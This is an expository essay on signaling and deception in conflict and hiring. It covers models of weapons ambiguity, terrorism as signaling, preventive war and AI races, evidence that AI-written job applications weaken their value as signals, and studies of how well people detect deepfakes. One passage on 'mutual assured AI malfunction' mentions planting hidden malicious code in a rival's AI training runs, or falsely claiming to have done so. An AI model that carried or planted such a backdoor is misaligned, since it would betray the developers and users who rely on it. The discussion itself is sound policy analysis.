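A weak state can also refuse to say what weapons it has. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modeled a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power can pay to develop weapons of mass destruction, though the attempt may fail, and it can admit or refuse inspectors who never make mistakes. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist, which attacks if it thinks the small power is unarmed.

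Doubt about whether a target is armed can be enough to deter an opportunist. Suppose a big power gains 1 by attacking, loses a further 5 if the target turns out to be armed, and loses 1 by leaving an armed target alone. If m is the probability that the target is armed, attacking yields 1 − 5m and holding back yields −m, so the big power holds back whenever m is above 1/4. An unarmed state that invites inspectors gives up this protection. Baliga and Sjöström cite the example of Saddam Hussein, who refused to remove all doubt about weapons that Iraq no longer had.

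So in this situation, a fabricated photograph of a weapons plant would only have to keep the rival's estimate above one in four, even if it convinced nobody.

In the model, small powers that have the weapons also prefer to stay silent, because revealing them could provoke an attack. A few small powers are of a "crazy" type that might share weapons with terrorists. These states gain the most from having weapons, so if a small power unexpectedly reveals its arsenal, the big power suspects that it is one of them. If the big power would lose 6 by leaving such a state armed and 4 by attacking, it does better to attack. Armed states' silence also helps unarmed ones, because the big power cannot infer from silence that a state has no weapons.

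Doubt also reduces the number of weapons. In the cases the paper focuses on, every small power tries to arm if its capabilities are always disclosed, because an unarmed state invites attack. Without disclosure, doubt gives an unarmed state some protection, so it has less reason to arm. If weapons are expensive to develop, even the big power is better off without inspections, whether it is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. If they are cheap, some opportunists prefer inspections because they want to find out who is unarmed.

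The small power does not always gain, because some opportunists will gamble on attacking an armed state that they would have left alone had it disclosed its weapons. The result also depends on the big power being unable to promise credibly that it will leave an unarmed state alone. If it could, inspections would do much less to encourage arming.

Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, gives a different reason for a country to be vague about its strength. It may face one adversary that would attack if it looked weak and another that would attack first if it seemed to be developing a strong military, so revealing either strength or weakness could prompt an attack. Hummel finds that whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

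### Attacks that signal resources

Groups that use terrorism are weak by definition, since they cannot defeat a government's army. Kydd and Walter treat terrorist violence as costly signaling. If al-Qaida had only told the United States on September 10, 2001 that it could kill 3,000 Americans, the message would have been cheap talk.

Some terrorist groups are much weaker than others, and a government does not know how many fighters or how much money a group has left. *Terrorism and signalling* (Lapan and Sandler, 1993) and *The Scale of Terrorist Attacks as a Signal of Resources* (Overgaard, 1994) treat this as a signaling problem. In Overgaard's model, a group signals its resources through the size of its attack. The government's best level of retaliation depends on what the group has left, so a group has a reason to look richer than it is.

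The number of bombs a group sets off is a partly honest signal of its strength. For example, a group with ten bombs can set off five and keep five. A group with only five can stage the same attack but then has none left, so the government may infer its weakness when no more attacks follow. To be recognized immediately, the stronger group has to set off at least six. Damage is a poorer guide to strength than the number of bombs, because a cheap device can be devastating. The bomb that exploded at the World Trade Center in 1993 cost about $400 and did about $550 million in damage.

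Some groups want the government to strike back hard because a crackdown helps them mobilize more supporters. Spaniel (2019), in *Rational Overreaction to Terrorism*, asked why a government would do so. In the model, the government does not know whether a group's audience sympathizes with its cause, and weaker groups sometimes attack to seem strong. If the government never responded with a large operation, weaker groups could bluff safely. It therefore sometimes launches one to make bluffing risky, even though it knows it may be overreacting.

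AI-generated footage probably makes little difference to the government in these models, because a government usually knows whether a bomb went off in its own capital. Donors and recruits abroad have less information, so a weak group could more easily fool them with a faked attack.

### How expected strength invites attack

A claim of future strength can provoke a rival that a claim of present strength would deter, because the rival cannot hold a rising state to its promises. Fearon called this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out when it would lead a rational state to take preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage intended to stop a rival before it becomes stronger. The rivals in Powell's model know everything about each other, so the war does not result from deception or error.

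In a numerical example, two states divide a benefit worth 100 every year. A war would give the winner the whole benefit for good but would destroy 10% of it. One state, the riser, is growing stronger. It would have a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance from next year on.

1. If the rival fights today, it expects 70% of 90, or 63 a year.
2. To keep the peace, the riser must therefore give the rival something worth at least 63 a year.
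3. From next year on, the riser could get 60% of 90, or 54 a year, by fighting. Nobody would believe a promise by the riser to accept less than that, so the rival can count on at most 46 a year.
4. The riser can offer the rival all 100 this year as compensation. By the fourth year, the rival would still have done better by fighting at the start.

A rival that cares about the future therefore attacks now. Powell's general condition for such an attack, when states are patient, is that the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by the share of the benefit that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. Here the shift is 0.3 and the surviving share is 0.9, so the product is 0.27, well above the 0.1 destroyed. If war destroys 10% of the benefit, an expected shift of more than about 11 percentage points meets the condition. If it destroys 30%, the shift must exceed about 43 points.

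Better information does not solve this problem and can make things worse. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which moved closer to war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

In Powell's model, the rising state really is growing stronger. If a weak state only claims to be growing stronger and its rival believes it, the rival faces the same calculation.

| What the rival believes about the sender's chance in a war | What the rival expects from fighting now, per year | The most it can count on in peace, per year | Effect |
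|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, now and later | 63 | 73 | Peace, and the sender gets at most 37 |
| 60% already | 36 | 46 | Peace, and the sender can hold out for as much as 64 |
| 30% now, 40% from next year | 63 | 64 | Peace |
| 30% now, 60% from next year | 63 | 46 from next year | Attack |

The sender's true chance of winning a war is 30% in every row. It can get nearly twice as much by convincing the rival that it is already strong, but convincing the rival that it will be just as strong in a year provokes a war that it will probably lose. Small boasts about the future do no harm until the expected gain outweighs the cost of fighting. A weak actor that wants to talk about its weapons program would do better to claim that the weapon is finished.

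Powell found that the same condition covers advantages from striking first, because a state that waits gives the other side the advantage. In this example, no bargain is safe if a state's chance of winning is more than 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. Displaying a weapon that works best in a surprise attack can therefore undermine crisis stability even if nobody expects either side to grow stronger.

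Power can also shift because a state chooses to arm, rather than because its economy grows. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) showed that if everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. But if the state might arm undetected and present the result as a fait accompli, its adversaries may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

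Rivals learn little from a denial. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* observes that Iran calls its nuclear program peaceful, and that it would say the same if the program were not peaceful.

### Claims of progress in an AI race

Claims about AI often describe both present and future capabilities. A company may announce what its newest model can do and how soon the next one will surpass it. None of the works discussed below models a false claim about AI progress, so any conclusions about exaggeration drawn from them are inferences.

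A state may respond to a rival's claim of AI capability by racing faster. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have modeled technology races in which states are unsure of one another's progress. A simpler example shows the basic problem. Suppose a state developing advanced AI can work carefully or rush, and winning is worth 100. Rushing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves the state with nothing. A careful state has a 95% chance of winning against a rival that is far behind, 50% against one that is level and 5% against one that is far ahead. For a rushing state that avoids disaster, the chances are 99%, 80% and 10%.

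| Where the state thinks its rival is | If the loser keeps 40 | If the loser keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Careful (97 against 89) | Careful (95 against 89) |
| Level | Rush (79 against 70) | Rush (72 against 50) |
| Far ahead | Careful (43 against 41) | Rush (9 against 5) |

A laggard that fakes parity makes the leader rush, whether the leader sees losing as tolerable or ruinous. The bluff does the laggard little good if the rush ends in a disaster that hits it too. Claiming a huge lead has a less certain effect. If the rival can tolerate losing, it may stop taking risks because it is unlikely to catch up. If it sees losing as ruin, it rushes despite its poor odds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions a similar danger, that frightened governments might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

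The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the result in the bottom row depends heavily on them, but it shows why the same exaggeration might slow one rival down and spur another on.

### Sabotage instead of a race

A frightened government could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to building superintelligence on its own. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed.

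- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything close to it.
- If so, China will act to prevent it. The possible means range from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centers, and Delaney counts the premise as true if they delay American AI by at least six months.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

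Delaney puts the chances of these at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it, so the chance that all three hold is about 25%.

Delaney collects critics' objections to each step of the argument. Even a superintelligence might not be able to disable every nuclear weapon, so a country with a surviving arsenal would not be helpless. China might fear American retaliation or expect to catch up quickly by copying. The critics also see no clear point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so the United States could advance gradually without ever reaching one. It could also move its computers underground or spread training over many sites. Defenders of the argument reply that vague threats deter too, and that a saboteur could start with small attacks and escalate to show it is serious.

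If MAIM describes the world correctly, exaggerating a lead invites sabotage, and the least destructive forms of sabotage increase that risk. Under Powell's condition, a state will tolerate a larger shift in power when preventing it would destroy more. If war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, the state will tolerate a shift of up to 11 points, but if war would destroy only 1%, it will tolerate about one point. The comparison with sabotage is loose, because war in Powell's model settles the matter and sabotage only buys time. Still, a boast too vague to justify a missile strike might be enough to justify a cyberattack.

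Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Observers with these doubts would discount a boast based on those models, whether or not it was true.

The effect of a boast also depends on who makes it, because the gap between the countries matters more than how advanced either one is. If a state that is behind pretends to be level, a lone victory by the leader looks less likely. If it pretends to be far ahead, it makes itself the target. A state that really is far ahead has strong reason to hide its strength, as China did in 1950. Rivals who understand this will not be reassured by a lack of visible progress, and they might act on suspicion alone, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

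Under MAIM, a would-be saboteur can also bluff. Delaney writes that China might plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, "or claim that they have done so". The claim alone could stop the United States from trusting its own models in the military uses that a decisive advantage would depend on. The claim is easy to make, and the developer could dismiss it only if it were confident that its model contained nothing hidden. Threats of open attack are less persuasive because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and the United States might wrongly take the next one for a bluff.

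### Why reassurance is hard, and why doubt helps

A leading state could instead try to persuade its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, a policy they call restraint. They describe two obstacles, the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that promises and penalties may seem trivial to a country once AI has made it overwhelmingly strong, even if they seem weighty today. The second is that a country's intentions can change, because new leaders take office and power may change the current ones.

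Spending money to prove good intentions does not help. In Fearon's games, a determined leader can outspend a bluffer, but here an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it plans to exploit its dominance afterward. It would therefore match whatever the restrained state was willing to spend and wait until it was dominant. Rivals would learn more from a public commitment, but the penalty for breaking it would have to outweigh the gains from domination. Patell and Guest think it more promising for a state to put valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment, though there is little precedent for this.

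Their more hopeful point is that real rivals are uncertain. A foreign government may doubt that AI can deliver decisive superiority, that the United States is on track to get it, or that the United States would use it to crush others. Suppose the government thinks each of these three things has an independent 50% chance of being true. It then puts its chance of being crushed at 12.5%, and if it would risk a preventive attack only above 20%, it waits.

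An exaggerated claim uses up this margin. If American companies' boasts raise the first two probabilities to 80% each, the chance of being crushed rises to 32%. To bring it back below 20%, the United States would have to cut the third probability from 50% to about 31% through promises that are hard to make credible. The boast need not come from the government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers who saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

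Rivals also have options between waiting and attacking. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment short of war. This gives a rising state less to gain from pretending to be cooperative, so the declining state can trust its cooperation more.

A sender may also find it hard to take back an exaggerated claim that has frightened its rivals. Patell and Guest write that, to be sure the United States has no dangerous AI, rivals would need to know that the systems they can see are harmless and that no others exist. Confirming that there are no others might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Rivals would need the same proof from a state that had falsely claimed to have a secret AI program and then tried to admit it.

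## Evidence from hiring, where AI made a costly signal cheap

A job application can work like the diploma in Spence's example, because someone who understands the job needs less effort to write a good letter. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could produce such a letter with almost no effort. Economists had detailed records of what employers did before and after the release, but nobody has comparable records of how governments react to military displays.

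### What a tailored application was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and more than 99.9% of the applications came from people who had never worked for that employer. Employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

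To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned customization, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were general, such as clear English and a professional tone. Customization counted double, and workers who pasted nearly the same text into several applications got no credit for it. They also measured the time each worker took between opening the job post and applying.

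Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (about three points out of 18) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average asking price was about $149. Employers paid for customization, but there was no clear sign that they paid for good general writing. The average application took only about a minute and a half, but workers scored higher when they spent longer, and those who did were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

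By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the website's AI tool averaged 11.9. Among workers who used the tool, those who took longer scored lower. A high score no longer predicted that the work would go well.

Proposal scores were more spread out than before, presumably because some workers used AI and others did not. In Vaccari's pooling example, by contrast, proposals all end up looking alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was no longer a good guide to ability.

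### How quickly employers stopped trusting letters

In April 2023, the website launched its AI tool, which wrote a cover letter in one click. Only members who paid at least $8.95 a month could use it, and employers could not see who had. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzed 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

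Workers with access to the tool might have differed from other workers in other ways, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They subtracted the change in letters among workers without access from the change among workers with it, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model, a month before the tool arrived, so the researchers also had to assume that GPT-4's effects had settled by then. Access made letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored, and using the tool made them 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters improved the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5%, but this estimate did not hold up in the researchers' robustness checks.

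The paper's main result is that the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch (51% in the paper's first version). The link with job offers disappeared. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, without a control group, so they may include the effects of ChatGPT and anything else that changed in those months. The drop may also understate the total effect of AI, because the data begin after ChatGPT's release, when Galdin and Silbert's figures show that employers had already begun to discount proposals.

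Only about one letter in six was written with the tool. The link to callbacks weakened by 70% for those letters, but it also weakened by 36% for the rest. Some of the other applicants may have used ChatGPT on their own, but the pattern still fits the prediction that easy fakes hurt honest senders.

The results also show that weak writers gained more from AI than strong ones, so employers could not discount every letter by the same amount, as the receiver does in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model.

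### Who gets the jobs

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if applications stopped carrying any information. They modeled the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to write good proposals, and then removed the proposals. Employers in the model then had to choose by price and by the facts on a worker's profile.

In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need more money to make a job worthwhile, so employers hired them less often when choosing mainly by price.

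| Worker's ability | Worker's cost of doing the job | Change in hiring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | Lowest fifth | −15% |
| Top fifth | Highest fifth | −24% |
| Bottom fifth | Lowest fifth | +14% |
| Bottom fifth | Highest fifth | +39% |

Average wages fell by 5%. Employers came out slightly ahead, by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

In the missile example, easy faking hurt strong senders without helping weak ones. But an employer who stops trusting letters usually still hires somebody, so a job that an able worker loses often goes to a weaker one.

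The real market changed less than the simulated one. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, and wages held steady. The two results are compatible because the simulation removes all the information in proposals, whereas real employers still gave letters some weight and could rely more on other evidence. Completion rates also don't measure whether a better applicant missed out.

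### Recruiters who cannot tell

Employers on Freelancer.com discounted letters from the AI tool more heavily than other letters, so they may have recognized some of them. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test in which recruiters could not recognize letters written with AI. In the test, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from each company graded the letters without knowing who had used it.

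ChatGPT improved the letters by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the weakest letters improved most. It made no detectable difference to the recruiters' willingness to offer an interview, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing, while ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but made the text harder to read.

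The researchers then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. One group learned that some applicants had used ChatGPT and had to say which. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Guesses this inaccurate would not help the observer in the missile example.

Another group learned exactly which letters had involved ChatGPT. They gave higher marks to the best letters they knew to be unaided and were more likely to want to interview the writers, but they did not mark down those involving ChatGPT. The researchers used only twelve letters in all, so this result rests on very few. Still, it suggests that reliable information about how a signal was made can restore some of its value to strong senders, even if observers cannot tell for themselves how it was made.

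### When AI makes experts easier to recognize

A signal can become easier to produce without becoming less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches and 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged them. Each writer wrote about a field they knew and one they did not, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. The judges knew whether ChatGPT had been available, and estimated the probability that the writer was an expert.

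With ChatGPT, the pitches looked better and more alike, and the judges' errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure of error. The plain average of squared errors barely moved, from 0.30 to 0.31. Half the pitches came from experts, so a judge who answered "50%" every time would have had a lower error, 0.25. The judges therefore read too much into the pitches even without AI, and AI may reduce accuracy more when observers use a signal well.

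The result was the opposite for writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the novices, and judges became more accurate about these writers by the squared-error measure. By the paper's other measure of accuracy, the difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that experts with limited English still know their industry's vocabulary and can use it to steer ChatGPT, while novices cannot.

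In the researchers' model, both results depend on whom the tool helps more. Observers learn less if it helps novices catch up, and more if it helps experts pull far enough ahead. As in Spence's example, the result depends on the gap between the two types. Generated missile videos reduce what observers learn, because they help a state without the missile far more than one that can film its own. An armed group with real successes but no skill at documenting them might be an exception.

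### From letters to track records

As cover letters became less influential, employers relied more on workers' histories on the website. Freelancer.com computes a reputation score from past reviews and uses it to rank applicants. In the data from Cui and colleagues, the link between this score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the AI tool appeared, although its link with final offers did not change. *Making Talk Cheap* reports that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth $28 before ChatGPT and $46 by the spring of 2024.

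A review from a paying customer is harder to generate than a letter, but reviews can't fully replace letters. Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could observe about workers besides their bids and proposals, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation scores also don't help talented newcomers. The shift toward reviews therefore favors established workers, and employers may pass over abler ones.

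Other replacements cost the observer more. In the experiments by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, judges were asked hypothetically what they would pay for a background check or market study, and they said about $2 more per pitch, on top of $37, when the writer could use ChatGPT. Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton expects recommendations to gain value even if AI helps write them, because a recommender who vouches for a bad candidate loses credibility. In Fearon's sense, the recommender is tying their own hands on the applicant's behalf. An ally or an inspection agency that vouches for a state's claims takes a similar risk.

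### What carries over to rival states

Wright told Columbia Business School that the findings apply to nearly any field where persuasion and expertise meet, "even politics", but none of the four studies tested that. The loss of trust in honest letters probably carries over to other fields, since it requires only that observers cannot tell real displays from fakes.

More surprisingly, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened in the first month, although most employers on Freelancer.com hire for one-off projects and had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. Over the first five months, it fell by 28.5% even among employers who had made no hires in the months before the launch. They may have read about AI in the news or noticed how many polished letters they were getting. Governments, too, could start discounting footage before a fake has fooled them. But the link fell by 51%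 among employers with earlier hires, so experience mattered a good deal. A government may see a particular rival unveil a new weapon only once in a decade, and it doesn't have fifty similar displays to compare it with.

Track records will be harder for governments to use than for employers. Freelancer.com collects a rating after each job, and neither the worker nor the employer controls the archive. Wars are rare, and a state's record in the last one may reveal little about a drone force it has built since. Like a talented newcomer to the platform, a state with a new and real capability has no record to point to, only the kind of display that rivals have stopped trusting. A state with a strong old reputation and a decayed army benefits when rivals rely on track records instead.

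The stakes are also lower in hiring. The average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's sample was about $110, so an employer can take a chance on a doubtful applicant. A government facing a nuclear-armed rival can't take that kind of chance, so its behavior could change much less than its beliefs.

The hiring results probably apply best to people who choose among many senders, such as donors deciding which rebel group to fund or investors comparing AI companies. Like employers, they can move their money to a sender with a better record. In both cases, weak senders can gain at the expense of strong ones.

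Rival states also have more reason and more means than freelancers to corrupt whatever replaces the old signal. Freelancers wanted work and competed mainly with one another, and they had no quick way to invent a history of satisfied customers in the months that Cui and colleagues observed. The researchers warn that AI may erode other signals over time. A weak state that learns its rival now ignores video and trusts radio intercepts or satellite counts can try to fake those instead.

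## Experiments on how leaders and the public judge signals and fakes

In experiments on how people judge a rival state, members of the public, and occasionally politicians, read about a crisis and predict how the rival will behave. Most signaling experiments measure beliefs about a rival's resolve, or willingness to fight, so they offer only indirect evidence about how people judge displays of capability.

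### Does a costlier threat persuade more people?

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost is avoidable. Recombining these properties gives two more kinds of cost. An installment cost comes later but is unavoidable, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A reducible cost comes up front, but the sender recovers some of it by carrying out the threat.

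President Kennedy's announcement of the blockade of Cuba in October 1962 included a reducible cost. Kennedy also evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo naval base, which did little to improve the odds of winning a war but reduced the losses one would bring. Shortly before Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties.

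In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
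|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tightly tied hands both made the threat more believable than one with no costly signal, as theory predicts. The gain from installment costs was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because people discount costs that X has not yet incurred.

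For these three kinds, a small cost did not raise credibility. Fearon had suspected this, because a sender that spends a little when it could have spent a lot shows how little it is prepared to spend. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both cost levels. People may have found it natural for X to fight to get its money back.

Comparisons between the four kinds of cost are less reliable than comparisons within each kind. A threat that costs X nothing is the same threat whichever kind of cost the questionnaire mentions, but its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four versions. When described in tied-hands terms, it scored higher than a threat with the maximum sunk cost. Quek assigned people to the versions at random, so the wording probably caused these differences.

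In the sunk-cost version, 54% of those who read a free threat thought X would carry it out. This doesn't prove that cheap talk works, because everyone in the experiment read some threat, and people may expect countries to fight over land anyway. In Quek's earlier games (2016), people played for real stakes, and the sender could buy a signal that should have been worth its price only to a determined sender. Determined senders paid more often, but receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. A free threat deterred 51% of receivers in an online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

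The receivers in Quek's experiment ignored small differences in a signal's cost, even though they knew the exact cost, unlike observers of a real display. This is a problem for models of cheap fakes, in which observers' trust falls steadily as fakes get cheaper.

### Leaders, committees and people who have made up their minds

Costly signals worked on both the public and the 89 current and former legislators in the Knesset study by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues. Another experiment by the same three researchers, listed on Kertzer's research page, described countries to ordinary citizens and varied many features at once to see which affected judgments of resolve. People relied heavily on a country's military capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision makers.

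The weight people gave to capabilities could help a bluffer. If people think a strong country is also a determined one, a fake display of strength can make the sender's threats more believable even though the sender has done nothing to back them up.

Prior beliefs can also determine which signals people see as costly. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. Respondents who had needed the least reassurance were the most likely to revise their view of Iran after a costly signal. Opinion therefore polarized, although under the usual models it should have converged. The result may not apply to displays of strength, because Iran was trying to show peaceful intentions. But it fits the Knesset finding that leaders' general outlook on foreign policy influenced how credible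 they found a signal.

Leaders usually make foreign policy decisions with a group of advisers. In a large experiment published in 2025, Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes compared groups with individuals. The groups started with a higher estimate of the adversary's resolve and changed it less in response to new information. If real cabinets behave like this, a display early in a crisis may influence them more than a better one later, and a correction may change their estimate less than it should.

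Three further group experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and two colleagues (2022) examined biases that make people more hawkish, such as reading hostile intent into a rival's actions. Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones.

*Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) tested bluffing in the laboratory, where players could run a risk in the hope that the other side would concede. The experiment varied the payoffs, group sizes and voting rules. Players' behavior departed from the standard equilibrium, the kind of solution used in the worked examples in earlier sections. Those examples are therefore better guides to the direction in which incentives push people than to how often people will bluff.

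A display can also alarm the rival it was meant to restrain. In matched surveys in China and the United States, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek (2024) found evidence that people read the other country's defensive moves as threatening, especially in China. Asking respondents to consider the other side's point of view changed which policies they preferred, often toward escalation.

### Can people tell generated media from real media?

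Observers who could reliably spot fakes would not need to infer anything from what they cost to make. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. The margin of error gave a range of 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. These figures are now mostly out of date, because the studies date from 2024 or earlier and generators have improved a great deal since.

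In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025), over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in an online quiz and were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, which are the closest thing in the quiz to a satellite picture of a base. People know faces well, but few know what a missile battery should look like from above.

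In the missile example, an observer whose check was 62% accurate would still attack after seeing a video that passed. Suppose again that three senders in ten are strong and every weak sender fakes. If the check is right 62% of the time for both real and fake videos, a video that passes is genuine with probability (0.3 × 0.62) / (0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.38), or about 41%. The check has to be right more than 70% of the time before a video that passes is more likely genuine than fake.

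Diel and colleagues found that measures such as training with feedback, AI assistance and exaggerating a fake's flaws raised people's average accuracy at spotting fakes to about 65%. This is still below the 70% the example requires, although professional footage examiners can do much better than briefly trained volunteers.

Automated detectors learn from known fakes, so they can perform much worse on fakes made with newer tools. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. The best open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard accuracy measure with this material than with older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. A government that buys a detector therefore has to keep replacing it, and cannot know how well it works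 on a rival's private generator until it has caught some of that generator's fakes.

AI-written text is even harder to detect. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* notes that neither software nor rules of thumb can reliably establish whether AI helped write a message, particularly when a person has mixed generated sentences with their own. An observer judging a written claim of strength may therefore have only its content and the sender's reputation to go on.

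### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar studied what people assume when, unlike players in a quiz, they haven't been told to look for fakes. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email, written by ChatGPT, was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's comments on a project.

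The researchers told one group that Alex had written the message unaided, a second that a chatbot had generated all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. The researchers standardized the ratings so that 0 is the average across all groups.

| What readers learned | Average impression of the sender |
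|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The two groups who knew whether AI was involved rated Alex very differently, with a gap of 1.69 standard deviations. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a clear penalty for messages that people knew AI had written or helped to write. But readers who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as readers who knew that Alex had written every word. They behaved as though the chance of AI involvement were zero, although 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

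Reminding readers that a chatbot might have written the message made them slightly more critical. Zhu and Molnar calculated, from where these readers' ratings fell between those of the two groups who were certain of the message's origin, that they put the chance of chatbot authorship at about 19%. The researchers call this overly positive, but it might be a sensible guess for an ordinary email. Participants reported sending AI-assisted messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, so only about one in six sent any on a typical day. There is stronger evidence that readers fail to allow for AI use in the group that heard nothing about it, which rated the message as if the chance were zero, when no sensible estimate in late 2024 was that low.

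*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants, gave the same result. The new messages included a dating profile and a text apologizing for a canceled dinner. Readers who heard nothing about AI assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer, so they treated the message as if it were still as costly a signal, in Spence's sense, as it was before AI.

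In an article for The Conversation, Molnar wrote that people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than those who rarely or never used it. When these frequent users learned that AI had written a message, they penalized the sender slightly less than the others did. People can therefore know how easy faking is and still not suspect a message they receive.

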